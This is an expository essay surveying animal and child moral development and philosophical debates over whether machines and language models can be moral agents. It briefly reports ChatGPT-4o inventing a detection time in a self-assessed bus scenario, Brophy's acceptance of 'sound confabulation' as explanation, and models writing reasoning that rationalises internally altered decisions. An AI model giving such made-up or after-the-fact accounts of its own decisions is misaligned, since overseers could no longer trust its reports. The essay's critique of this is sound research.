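Several studies found that babies under a year old prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down, and some psychologists took this as evidence of an early moral sense. In 2025 Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published an attempt by 37 laboratories to repeat the finding. About 49 per cent of the infants chose the helper, which is what we'd expect if they chose at random. This weakens the case that moral evaluation begins before children have learned much from other people, but it doesn't affect the evidence that toddlers help others.

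### Holding others to rules

Toddlers treat a shared activity as something they and their partner are doing together. If an adult suddenly stops playing, eighteen-month-olds point and call to get him to start again, even when they could carry on without him. When Warneken and his colleagues ran similar tests with three chimpanzees in 2006, none tried to get the partner to start again.

By about age three, children act as if they had made a commitment. A child who has already received her own reward from a joint task keeps working until her partner gets his. Vaish and Tomasello report that children of this age even turn down bribes to abandon a partner. If they want to leave a game they agreed to play, they first say or do something to let their partner know. When a partner leaves without doing so, they object.

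Joint commitment may not be unique to humans, though. In 2020 Raphaela Heesen and her colleagues interrupted bonobos that were grooming each other. The bonobos often went back to the same partner and used gestures to resume. This is close to what toddlers do but falls short of what three-year-olds do, because a bonobo that wants more grooming has reason to return to its groomer whether or not it feels bound to. It would be stronger evidence if a bonobo objected when its partner left for good.

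Rules that cover a whole group are harder to find in animals. Katrin Riedl, Tomasello and two others (2012) let chimpanzees open a trapdoor that made a thief lose the food it had stolen. Dominant chimpanzees did this when the food was their own, but not when the thief had robbed another chimpanzee, even one of their own relatives. People, by contrast, often punish wrongs that don't affect them.

De Waal observed high-ranking males stepping impartially into quarrels that weren't theirs, which seems to contradict this result. But he admitted that such policing benefits the animal that does it. A male that stops a fight between two youngsters, for example, keeps their mothers from joining in, which makes his own life easier. An animal can also want peace without thinking that either side broke a rule, just as a tired parent may separate two children without asking who started it.

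The behavior of low-ranking male macaques comes closer to rule-following. In one experiment, they would not approach females while the dominant male watched from inside a transparent box, but they mated freely as soon as the experimenters took him away. When he returned, they were unusually nervous and greeted him with exaggerated submission. The experimenters thought this showed an awareness of having broken a social code, but fear of punishment, which is how Mihailov explains such obedience, would explain the nervousness equally well. Research on dogs also gives reason for caution, since experiments have found that their guilty looks depend mainly on how the owner behaves.

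Young children enforce rules even when they have little to gain from doing so. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello showed two- and three-year-olds a new game, and then a puppet announced that it would play and did it wrong. Many of the children protested, and the three-year-olds often told the puppet what it was supposed to do, although its mistake didn't spoil anything for them. The children protested much less when the puppet did the same thing without claiming to play the game, so they were objecting to the broken rule rather than the movement itself.

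Children soon distinguish morality from conventions such as the rules of a game. Between three and six, they judge that a boy could wear a dress if an adult allowed it or if he lived somewhere with different customs, but that hitting an innocent child would be wrong even if an adult said it was fine. In a 2012 experiment by Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, three-year-olds objected to broken game rules mainly when the culprit belonged to their own group, but objected to harmful acts whoever committed them. This doesn't fit well with the part of Tomasello's account that derives moral norms from group membership. It would be less surprising if concern about harm came from the older capacity for sympathy, as de Waal thought.

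We can't tell from these differences between children and apes how much is innate. By the age of three, a child has heard "that's not how we do it" many hundreds of times, and adults have been praising and correcting her since before she could walk. No chimpanzee has been raised this way by other chimpanzees. The experiments show that children raised this way enforce norms very early. Tomasello's history also requires that natural selection gave children a special capacity to do so, which the experiments don't show. Arvan could accept all of the results and say that each generation learns morality from the last.

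### Planning ahead

Ayala held that only humans can anticipate the consequences of their acts and evaluate them. This is the easiest of his claims to test, and its strict version looks false.

Waiting for a better reward requires some sense of the future. Chimpanzees can wait for up to 18 minutes while treats pile up in front of them, and they play more with toys during the wait, apparently to distract themselves, as children do. But the treats are in plain sight, so a chimpanzee might be able to wait without thinking about the future.

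Choosing a tool for later is a better test. In 2008 Mathias and Helena Osvath offered two chimpanzees and an orangutan a choice between a grape and a plastic hose, which would be useful only about an hour later, for sucking up fruit soup. The apes usually took the hose. De Waal thinks such studies show that apes can override an immediate drive for the sake of a future need.

Some crows and jays do something similar. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and their colleagues kept western scrub-jays overnight in one of two rooms. The birds always got breakfast in one room and never in the other. One evening they were unexpectedly given pine nuts, which they could hide in either room. They hid more in the room without breakfast, where they would be hungry in the morning if kept there overnight. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found that ravens chose the right tool for a box that wasn't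 there, even when they had to wait until the next day to use it.

Critics doubt that the ravens pictured the next day. The ravens had learned that the tool opened the box and that the box contained food, so the tool may have become attractive in itself, as banknotes are to people. In 2018 Johan Lind showed in a simulation that this kind of simple learning could reproduce the results from ravens and apes. The jays' behaviour is harder to explain this way, because they had never hidden food in those rooms and so had no reward to learn from.

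Ayala could rightly reply that finding a tool for tomorrow differs from foreseeing that a bullet will kill. No experiment has shown an animal considering how its act will affect someone else next week. But animals seem to anticipate social trouble. De Waal reports that chimpanzees groom each other more in the period before keepers bring food, when squabbles are likely. Young chimpanzees wrestling with a much smaller playmate also laugh more when the playmate's mother is watching, which may reassure her that the game is friendly. Both behaviors could be habits that work without foresight. Still, it would be strange if apes could plan ahead to get soup with a hose but could never anticipate a fight.

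It is less clear whether animals evaluate outcomes in Ayala's sense. An ape that passes up a grape to get soup later is comparing two outcomes and preferring one. But Ayala thought value judgements also require putting things into abstract classes, which the planning experiments don't test. The experiments do make his sharp threshold less plausible, because the ability to act for a future benefit comes in degrees and also exists in birds, whose last common ancestor with us lived over 300 million years ago.

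### Shared, disputed and so far only human

On the evidence so far, the abilities that people associate with morality did not all arrive together:

| Capacity | In other animals | In young children |
|---|---|---|
| Making up after a fight | Shared by many species | Present |
| Helping others in distress | Shared, though the motive is disputed | Clear by about eighteen months, with good evidence of concern |
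| Acting for a future need | Shared by apes and some corvids, though how they do it is disputed | Develops gradually |
| Objecting to poor treatment by someone in particular | Probably shared by chimpanzees and long-tailed macaques | Present |
| Objecting to getting less than another | Disputed, with bonobos the best current candidates | Present by about four |
| Giving up an unfair advantage | Disputed in chimpanzees, with little evidence for it | Appears early after joint work, later with windfalls |
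| Holding a partner to a commitment | Disputed in bonobos | Clear by about three |
| Enforcing a rule as a bystander | So far found only in humans, though apes police fights | Clear by about three |
| Judging acts wrong whatever those in charge allow | So far found only in humans | Present between three and six |

De Waal's account fits the evidence best in the upper rows, and Tomasello's in the lower ones. Fairness, which de Waal counted among the building blocks of morality, now looks more like something humans added. The experiments in the last two rows also depend heavily on language, since children show what they think of a rule largely by talking about it. Most of these experiments would miss an ape that silently disapproved of a theft between two others.

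## Whether a machine without a mind can be a moral agent

Researchers who study animals try to find out why they behave as they do, for example whether a rat frees its cagemate out of concern. Some philosophers think a machine could be a moral agent even if its actions don't come from concern or any other mental state. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "moral agent", since several of them use the term for things nobody could sensibly blame.

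### Four grades of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), divided machines into four grades:

- An *ethical-impact agent* has good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine has to give out the right amount of money, and a warning device in a plane alerts the pilots when they are close to the ground.
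- An *explicit ethical agent* applies general ethical principles to particular situations and can find reasonable solutions when the principles conflict. Moor's examples come from fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots consult three laws before they act, and the first law forbids them to harm humans.
- A *full ethical agent* can do this too, but also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about things). Normal adult humans are the main example.

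Only the fourth grade clearly includes responsibility. Moor thought researchers should aim for the third, because explicit ethical agents would be useful and philosophically interesting, but simple enough that people could eventually build them. He imagined a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and decides whom to help first, perhaps more fairly than officials would. He thought such a robot would act *from* ethical principles, not just in accordance with them.

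Moor compared ethics to chess to explain how a robot could act from principles without consciousness or free will. A chess program has neither, but it plays well because it gets the right information and makes good moves. However, the rules of chess determine who wins regardless of the players' reasons for their moves. In ethics, as Sorell pointed out, the reasons matter as well as the results. People waiting for aid may not care why a robot sends it, as long as it arrives. That is a good reason to use the robot, but it doesn't show that the robot acts from principles.

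### Levels of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further than Moor and argued that moral agency itself requires no free will, mental states or responsibility. In their view, whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are the features someone has chosen to track, each with a range of possible values.

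Floridi restates the argument in a later chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, where he explains levels of abstraction with an overheard conversation about what is probably a car. Anne might buy it, so she mentions its alarm and its single previous owner. Ben likes tinkering and talks about the engine and the paintwork. Carole, an economist, talks about running costs and market value. All three describe the same car correctly, each at a different level of abstraction.

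If all we record is whether something affects its surroundings, a person is no different from an earthquake. To exclude earthquakes, Floridi and Sanders add three criteria. They treat anything that might be an agent as a system that has various possible states and rules for moving between them:

- interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other
- autonomy: the system can change its state without a direct stimulus from the environment
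- adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

"Autonomy" means much less here than it usually does in moral philosophy, where it often refers to governing oneself by principles.

One of Floridi's examples is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it might face. Each box holds coloured beads, with a different colour for each move Menace could make from that position. On Menace's turn, the operator opens the box for the current position and takes out a bead at random to choose the move. If Menace loses the game, the operator removes a bead for each move it made, which makes those moves less likely in future. If it draws or wins, the operator adds beads for those moves. After enough games,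 Menace never loses.

Suppose someone watches a long series of games but cannot see the boxes. Menace is interactive because it responds to its opponent's moves. It appears autonomous because it doesn't always make the same move from the same position, and adaptable because its results improve, as if it were changing how it chooses moves. At this level Menace is an agent.

If the observer can also see the beads and read the operator's instructions, the rule that seemed to change turns out to be fixed: take a bead at random, then add or remove beads depending on the result. Only the contents of the boxes have changed, and these are part of Menace's state. At this level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent. Floridi thinks most modern software is like Menace with its boxes closed, because users cannot see the code.

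### Good and evil as thresholds

Floridi considers an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. He imagines two agents, H and W, that look after hospital patients and revise their procedures when a treatment fails. H kills a patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine. Floridi argues that if we cannot tell which is which by observing them, we should agree that machines can be moral agents.

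Floridi and Sanders define good and evil agents mathematically. A threshold function combines the values of the observables into a single number, and people set a maximum for that number, called the tolerance. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the tolerance, and evil if any action exceeds it. For an email filter, the number might be the percentage of messages it missorts. If the tolerance is 1 per cent, a filter that missorts 8 in every 1,000 messages is good, and one that missorts 12 is evil.

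The definition is precise, but people make all the moral judgements when they choose the function and the tolerance, and they could choose badly. In one of Floridi's examples, which he admits is a little contrived, a game-playing program behaves unethically if it still loses after enough practice, because a weak opponent might make the game sell poorly. Most people would call this a defect rather than a wrong. The definition also, oddly, makes an agent evil after one violation, so nearly every human would be evil unless the function averages over many actions.

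### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi agrees that blaming an email filter would be ridiculous, and he avoids this by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something good or bad if it is the source of it. To be responsible as well, it must have had the right mental states, such as an intention to cause it. In the Greek myth, Oedipus killed his father and married his mother although he had tried to avoid both. Floridi considers him accountable for both but not responsible. This sense of accountability is much weaker than Watson's, which involves answering to other people.

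Floridi also counts search-and-rescue dogs as moral agents because they save lives, even though the search is only a game to them. Rowlands would not call such a dog even a moral subject unless concern for the missing person sometimes motivated it. Binti Jua would be a moral agent in Floridi's sense even if she had thought the boy was a toy. Floridi's moral agents therefore include animals and machines that have never been motivated by moral considerations.

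Floridi uses the term so broadly mainly for a practical reason. Large teams write software, often with components made by other people, and some programs keep changing after release. When such a program does harm, there may be no individual clearly at fault. If investigators recognise the program itself as the source, they can modify, disconnect or delete it without first finding someone to blame, much as antivirus software repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file. Floridi adds that moral evaluation is wider than blame, since good parents evaluate what small children do before the children are responsible for it.

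These are good reasons to look for the source of a harm, but they don't show that the source is a moral agent. When a car's brakes fail, engineers find the fault and the manufacturer recalls the car without needing to call the brakes a moral agent. The comparison with children doesn't help much either. Parents tell a child that hitting is wrong partly because she is beginning to understand what that means, and an email filter is not.

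### Too many agents, and too many levels

The criteria seem to admit too much. Floridi describes a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath. He says the paint is an agent when described at a level that includes both the vibrations and the electrical changes. On a bridge, its warnings could save lives, so by his definition it would apparently be a moral agent. He could reply that his criteria still exclude most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, and that he isn't proposing to praise the paint. This makes the conclusion harmless but much less interesting, because if paint can be a moral agent, we still need to know why humans are subject to moral demands and paint is not.

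The hospital example has a related problem, because it works only if the observables leave out motives. In Strawson's example, someone treading on your hand by accident may look the same as someone doing it out of contempt if you can see only the foot, but the difference still matters. Floridi answers that we have no guaranteed access to anyone's mental states, and that these become relevant only when we ask about responsibility. But people often learn about motives from what someone says and does at other times. If investigators found that H had stood to inherit the patient's house, they would learn something important about H without direct access to H's mental states.

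Critics can also object that the choice of level decides the answer. Menace is an agent to someone who only watches its games but not to someone who opens the boxes, and it seems strange that learning how a machine works could stop it from being a moral agent. Floridi says that some levels suit a given purpose better than others, and that people who use the same level can compare their conclusions. A defender could add that humans are in the same position. If scientists ever described the brain as a system that follows fixed rules for updating its state, humans would not be adaptable at that level, but we wouldn't conclude that there had never been any moral agents.

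This reply shows that the problem isn't peculiar to machines. But it also suggests that adaptability should not depend on what an observer can see. Menace gets better by playing whether or not anyone looks in the boxes. If this improvement is what makes it adaptable, it remains an agent when the boxes are open, but then the argument depends much less on levels of abstraction. That method can also support a different conclusion. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses it to bring out differences between human moral agents and computers, and asks whether a program that changes its own code could ever free its designer from responsibility.

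Whether a language model meets Floridi and Sanders's 2004 criteria for moral agency depends partly on the level of abstraction at which it is described. Someone who corrects a chatbot may see it behave differently for the rest of the conversation, so to her it is adaptable. To an engineer it may not be, because the numbers the model learned in training usually stay fixed while people use it, and the correction has only been added to the text it responds to. The model's autonomy also depends on the product. A chatbot usually does nothing until someone sends a message, while an AI agent may take hundreds of steps on a task before its user writes again. By these criteria, the same model could be a moral agent in one product and not in another.

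### Johnson's moral entities

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that some levels of abstraction are simply the wrong ones for questions about moral agency, namely those that separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. Her own view is that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She starts from a traditional account on which an action must meet five conditions:

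1. The agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The mental states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect is on someone who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson thinks a computer can meet the last four conditions, if we let its internal states stand in for mental ones in the third. For example, changes inside a computer may make it send a signal that turns off a patient's life support. But she thinks it fails the first condition because it has no mental states, and that even if it had them, it would lack the kind of intention to act that comes from freedom. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each sees a gun within reach. John forms the intention to shoot her and Jack doesn't. Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom.

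Johnson does not think this makes computers morally neutral, as rocks are, because people design them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways and other people put them to use. If a landmine kills a child years after a war, neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it intended that death, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She says the same about a program that breaks into computers and learns the best way to do it. Its makers may no longer know exactly how it works, but they programmed the way it learns and took a risk by releasing it.

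Johnson and Miller's *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008) replied directly to Floridi and Sanders. It compared a traffic light with an officer directing traffic, as Tollon reports in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*. The two do the same job but are not morally the same, and Johnson and Miller object to reducing morality to the functions something performs.

Tollon objects that Johnson's requirement of freedom brings the whole debate about free will into the question of machine agency. Johnson concludes that computers can never be moral agents, but her argument only gives reason to be unsure, because she admits that human freedom is "somewhat mysterious" and that we cannot know whether a computer's unpredictability is like it in the way that matters.

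Having designers also doesn't prevent a machine from being an agent. If parents chose an embryo's genes to make their daughter kind, and then brought her up to be kind, she could still become a moral agent. The traffic light differs from the officer because it cannot consider reasons, and that would be true even if nobody had designed it. So Johnson's case against machine agency depends on her first condition. Design still matters because it shows why the makers should not escape scrutiny, even if the machine is an agent, just as a general who orders a massacre is responsible along with the soldiers who carry it out.

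In practice, Johnson and Floridi disagree less than their terminology suggests. Floridi also thinks the machine is not responsible and that the creators of artificial agents have special duties. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a lecture summary from Moritz College of Law, describes his view of AI as a new kind of agency without understanding or intention. These are similar to what Johnson thinks machines lack. They differ over whether people can always trace a harm back to someone. In the landmine case, Johnson's description is more useful because it directs attention to the people who made and laid the mine.

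In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) gives a related argument about language models that doesn't depend on free will. If a chatbot writes "I promise to remind you", people decide whether to rely on it and bear the consequences if no reminder comes. Fenoglio thinks that undertaking a commitment means having a place in a practice in which others can challenge and sanction you. A model doesn't get such a place by becoming more capable, so no test of its abilities could show that it has one. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines this place. If they could, he would need to explain when doing so would be appropriate, since fining a chatbot, for example, wouldn't by itself make it accountable.

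### Ten criteria for language models

Some philosophers think we can decide how to use these systems without settling whether they are moral agents. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models are not moral agents and asks how people should evaluate them before trusting them with morally important decisions. He thinks older standards such as full transparency and strict predictability suit programs that follow explicit rules, but not language models, whose answers vary and whose workings are hard to inspect. He proposes ten criteria instead:

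| Criterion | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Behave in line with widely accepted moral principles |
| Context sensitivity | Adjust to the morally relevant details of a situation |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a defined set of values and resist bias |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge uncertainty and reasonable disagreement |
| Systemic resilience | Keep behaving well under attack or stress |
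| Trustworthiness | Give people good reason to rely on it, mainly by meeting the other criteria |
| Corrigibility | Change its behaviour when people correct it |
| Partial transparency | Give useful explanations of its decisions |
| Functional autonomy | Handle morally important tasks without constant supervision |
| Moral imagination | Find good responses to new dilemmas and question flawed norms |

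These are criteria for moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason. Brophy calls this a form of moral competence, but that term usually implies that the system produces the outputs *because* of the morally relevant considerations. He does not require this, and he even allows the system's explanation of a decision to be a "sound confabulation", a good justification that may not describe how the system actually reached the decision. He points out that people also often think of their reasons afterwards.

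Brophy expects critics to call this moral fakery. He replies that he would accept an actor who only played a virtuous person, provided the actor reliably did what a virtuous person would do. This is a reasonable standard for a bus driver, whether human or machine. But it is hard to know whether the system will be reliable in situations nobody has tested. Engineers would need to know what produced its past decisions, and they can't learn this from a confabulation, even a sound one.

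To illustrate the criteria, Brophy had OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o play the decision-making system of a driverless public bus in July 2025. It responded to six scenarios:

- A passenger in a wheelchair is waiting to board in the snow.
- Some students are either playing roughly or bullying one another.
- One passenger reaches into another's bag, and two others seem to be dealing drugs.
- The brakes fail, and the bus must swerve towards either five jaywalking students or a woman with a stroller who is crossing legally.
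- A passenger tricks the system into stopping the bus in traffic and turning off its cameras.
- A violent offender with a genuine emergency responder's badge asks whether anyone is on board, while a witness hides at the back.

Many of the answers were sensible. For example, the bus would wait up to two minutes for the passenger in the snow and would report the suspected theft to human staff without accusing anyone.

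However, this is very weak evidence that the model met the criteria. Brophy had given it the section of his paper that explains them. Each prompt then named between two and four criteria for it to "primarily demonstrate", and his instructions told it to list the ones it had demonstrated, so the model was assessing its own answers. In each of the first five scenarios, it listed exactly the criteria that the prompt had named. In the sixth, it arranged its justification under the four named there. Together these cover all ten criteria, but a model that was good only at following instructions would have produced the same lists.

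Some of the criteria also require more than a written answer. The model listed corrigibility after writing that the bus would accept feedback and retraining, but nobody corrected it to see whether its behaviour changed. It listed systemic resilience after describing how the bus would recover from the attack, which never happened, and included a made-up claim that the bus had detected the problem within 3.2 seconds.

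In the brake failure case, Brophy's sample explanation gives priority to minimising casualties, which favours sparing the five students. ChatGPT-4o steered towards the students because they were breaking traffic rules and the woman was not. Brophy allows for different answers as long as they are ethically defensible, and perhaps both of these are. But if either choice is acceptable, we cannot learn much from the scenario about whether the model's judgement is good.

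Brophy ran the first five scenarios once each. He revised the sixth several times to make a difficult choice harder to avoid, and reported only the last version. He recognises that a simulated bus differs from a real one, but thinks a real one would probably behave as the model's answers described. A more informative test would hide the criteria from the model and ask independent judges to assess its answers. It would also subject the system to real attacks and corrections, and check what it did next.

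## Foresight, value judgment and choice in artificial agents

Ayala thought that only humans are intelligent enough to meet his three conditions for ethical behaviour: foresight, value judgment and choice. AI agents now do many things that used to require human intelligence, so they may meet the conditions too.

In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI agent, built on a language model, to manage bookings for its only heart scanner. One morning a doctor requests an urgent scan for a man with chest pain, but the day is full. The agent could cancel Mrs Bell's routine check that afternoon or ask a member of staff to decide. Mrs Bell's record shows that she has waited eleven weeks and that a volunteer is driving her forty miles to the hospital. The agent reads the record, cancels her appointment and sends her an apology.

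### Foresight

The agent shows foresight if, before cancelling, it represents how the cancellation will affect Mrs Bell, and if this representation affects its decision. Writing "Mrs Bell will have to wait longer" isn't enough, because the agent might write this and cancel for unrelated reasons. One test would be to change the record to show that a delay would postpone Mrs Bell's surgery. If the agent then looked for a different slot, its prediction would seem to affect its decision.

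AI agents often plan in writing. They set out the steps of a task, carry out the first, and revise the rest if something goes wrong. It is harder to tell whether a language model plans without writing the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a strict standard, under which a model plans a word only if something inside it represents the word in advance, causes the model to produce it, and causes the model to choose earlier words that fit it.

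Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "a" or "an" before "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, the largest usually got "an" right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". When the researchers switched off the internal features that represented the coming word, models that had correctly chosen "an" became less likely to do so.

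Rhyming couplets need planning over a longer stretch. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhymes at the line break, before it writes the second line. When they injected a representation of a different word, the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases across 25 poems. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models often rhymed successfully but seldom planned far ahead. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, looked for the effect in four small models. He replaced a model's whole internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline. Jacopin takes this as a limit on the original finding's scope, not a refutation, because his models were far smaller than Claude.

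*Where's the Plan* (2026) also suggests that model size matters. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had clear information at the line break about the coming rhyme. But being able to read a future word from a model's internal states doesn't show that the model uses that information. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model merely counted in twos, its later outputs would also be easy to predict.

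All these experiments are about words, and anticipating a rhyme is very different from anticipating what will happen to a patient. Written plans are more relevant to the hospital case. If the agent regularly avoids cancellations that it predicts will do harm, including in situations unlike any it met in training, it has the practical ability that Ayala described. He also wrote that foresight involves forming mental images of things that don't yet exist. If he meant images that someone experiences, a machine would need consciousness to have foresight, but his account of toolmaking doesn't seem to require this.

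### Value judgments

To meet Ayala's condition about value, an agent must see one outcome as preferable to another. Ayala thought this required abstraction, which is not much of an obstacle, since language models can easily classify one scan as urgent and another as routine. It is less clear whether an agent has preferences of its own that last from one decision to the next, or whether its ranking depends on how someone words the request.

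An influential 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues found stable preferences in language models. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. The choices were consistent enough to represent on a single scale of value, and larger models chose more consistently.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, used a harder test. If the hospital agent would cancel a routine check to attend to a patient with chest pain, it should also do so for a patient with worse chest pain and otherwise the same needs. They took 100 statements from the earlier study and made a "ladder" from each, with three weaker and three stronger versions. They had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a stronger version at least as often as a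 weaker one.

Across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences on average kept the right order throughout. The best result was 80.1 per cent, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. The models picked the stronger of two versions of the same statement about 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly, but they made ordering errors when they compared the versions with something else.

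Larger models were not reliably more coherent. With reasoning off, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25.3 per cent, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Reasoning raised all three scores, and the smallest version with reasoning outscored the largest without it. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

The test is very strict, because one small drop anywhere in a sequence of seven counts as a failure. On looser measures, the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. Ajayi and colleagues compare the models with an ideal of nearly 100 per cent, which people might not reach either. Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, with some human correction, and got the best score on them, which is another reason for caution.

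Scheduling also involves trading a benefit now against a benefit later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that models choosing between sooner and later rewards lack the stable preferences that people typically have. An agent with this weakness might cancel Mrs Bell's appointment on Tuesday and keep an identical one on Wednesday.

This would be a good reason not to leave the agent in charge of the scanner, but it wouldn't show that the agent can't make value judgments. Ayala's condition requires an ability to compare outcomes, not consistency in using it, and inconsistent people still make value judgments. The condition is also easy to meet, because economic and gastronomic preferences satisfy it. If ranking outcomes and acting on the ranking is enough, current AI agents meet it, although unreliably. If valuing something also means caring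 about it, the experiments don't show whether they do.

### What follows for intelligent machines

Ayala and Darwin wrote about living species, but their theories also have implications for machines. If Ayala was right in 1987 that his three abilities are enough for ethical behaviour, and if intelligence brings all three, then a sufficiently intelligent machine should have a moral sense. Darwin's proposition, however, was about animals with "well-marked social instincts". If these are also needed, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still have no conscience.

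Darwin's monkey regretted stealing food because it was attached to its companion. The hospital agent might have a complete record of cancelling Mrs Bell's appointment, and know that she was disappointed just as it knows her postcode, but have nothing that would make it regret the cancellation.

A highly intelligent machine that made no moral judgments would therefore be evidence against Ayala's stronger claim. Language models are a poor test of that claim because they learn from large amounts of text in which people judge each other. A model that condemns cruelty may have learned to do so from that text, so its judgment doesn't show that intelligence alone produces a moral sense. Developers also train models to be considerate, and this training might partly play the role that Darwin gave to social instincts. Ayala's weaker claim of 2010, that the three abilities are necessary, doesn't predict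 what an intelligent machine would be like.

### List's three conditions for free will

Ayala's own evidence for free will is of little help with machines. He appealed to people's experience of choosing, which we can't assume a machine has, and to their ability to explore alternatives, which even a chess program has in some sense. The philosopher List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a test that applies to humans, animals and machines alike. A being has free will if it meets three conditions:

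- intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires
- alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take
- causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List defends these conditions partly by pointing to distinctions judges already make. Someone who plans a crime meets all three, but a sleepwalker who hurts somebody doesn't. Judges don't ask whether the criminal could break the laws of nature or whether he chose everything that shaped his character.

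List uses Dennett's intentional stance, which explains and predicts a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it, to test whether something is an intentional agent. Dennett wrote that anything we can predict "usefully and voluminously" in this way is an intentional system by definition. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence that a system really has beliefs and goals, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

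The evidence counts only if explaining the system as an agent is clearly better than explaining it in other ways. List doesn't attribute free will to a thermostat or a chess computer, because we can explain what they do just as well, and more simply, by treating them as mechanisms. The hospital agent is a better candidate. Someone who knows that it aims to scan the sickest patients first, and that it takes the man with chest pain to be in danger, can understand why it cancelled Mrs Bell's appointment. Reading through the billions of calculations behind the cancellation wouldn't help them understand this.

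Critics reply that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which produces likely text without believing anything. List answers with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann. A system may predict text about the world better if it has an accurate picture of it, so training for prediction could produce states that work as beliefs. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question. The instability that Ajayi and colleagues found is therefore a problem for List's first condition, because it is hard to explain an agent's behaviour by its goals if those goals keep shifting.

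Another difficulty is that whether a mechanical explanation is feasible depends partly on us. Better tools might one day let engineers explain the hospital agent without mentioning goals. It would be odd if the agent then lost its free will, just as it was odd that Menace stopped being an agent when someone opened its matchboxes. List can say that the engineers would have lost some of their evidence, or learned that the agent never had free will, which is an advantage of treating the intentional stance as evidence. But this approach also means that our present inability to explain a system mechanically is fairly weak evidence of free will.

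### Two counterfactuals

List explains causal control with the example of someone who raises her arm to vote. On his account, her intention to vote yes causes her to raise her arm if she would not have raised it without that intention, and would also raise it in similar circumstances if she had the same intention. The exact state of her neurons is a worse explanation, because she would still have voted yes if a few of them had fired differently.

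For the hospital agent, the two conditions are:

1. If the agent had not intended to free Mrs Bell's slot, it would not have cancelled her appointment.
2. If it had the same intention in similar circumstances, it would cancel then as well.

The first would be false if the booking system automatically removed a routine appointment whenever a doctor marked a request as urgent, because Mrs Bell would then have lost her slot whatever the agent intended. The second would be false if the intention led to a cancellation only when the doctor's message happened to contain a particular word.

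Researchers can test claims like the first by changing a model's internal states. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models that decide whether to use a tool, as the hospital agent does when it cancels a booking. They could often predict a model's decision from its internal states, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered those states, the decision flipped in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model often wrote reasoning that rationalised the new decision instead of arguing against it.

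By contrast, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that similar changes hardly ever flipped the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The paper attributes this to such models largely working out their answers in the written reasoning. The two studies used different tasks, so both may be right. In either case, something inside the system makes a difference to what it does, as List requires. But the state that Esakkiraja and colleagues altered might be more like an urge to use a tool than an intention. To count as an intention, it should be connected to the agent's goals, so that the agent would drop it after learning, for example, that the man with chest pain had gone to another hospital.

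### Deterministic algorithms

A computer program can be deterministic, meaning that its exact state at one moment fixes what it does next. If the hospital agent runs this way, it seems it could not have done anything but cancel. Some compatibilists avoid this problem by saying that free will doesn't require alternatives, but List can't, because he thinks free will does require them.

List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. The agent's exact state on Tuesday morning allows only one outcome. But many exact states fit the description of an agent that wants to scan the sickest patients first and believes Mrs Bell's appointment is routine. Some of these states lead to a cancellation and others to a message asking staff to decide, so both are possible given only the description. List thinks free will concerns possibilities at this higher level, where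 we explain what agents do. He would say the same about people if their brains turned out to be deterministic.

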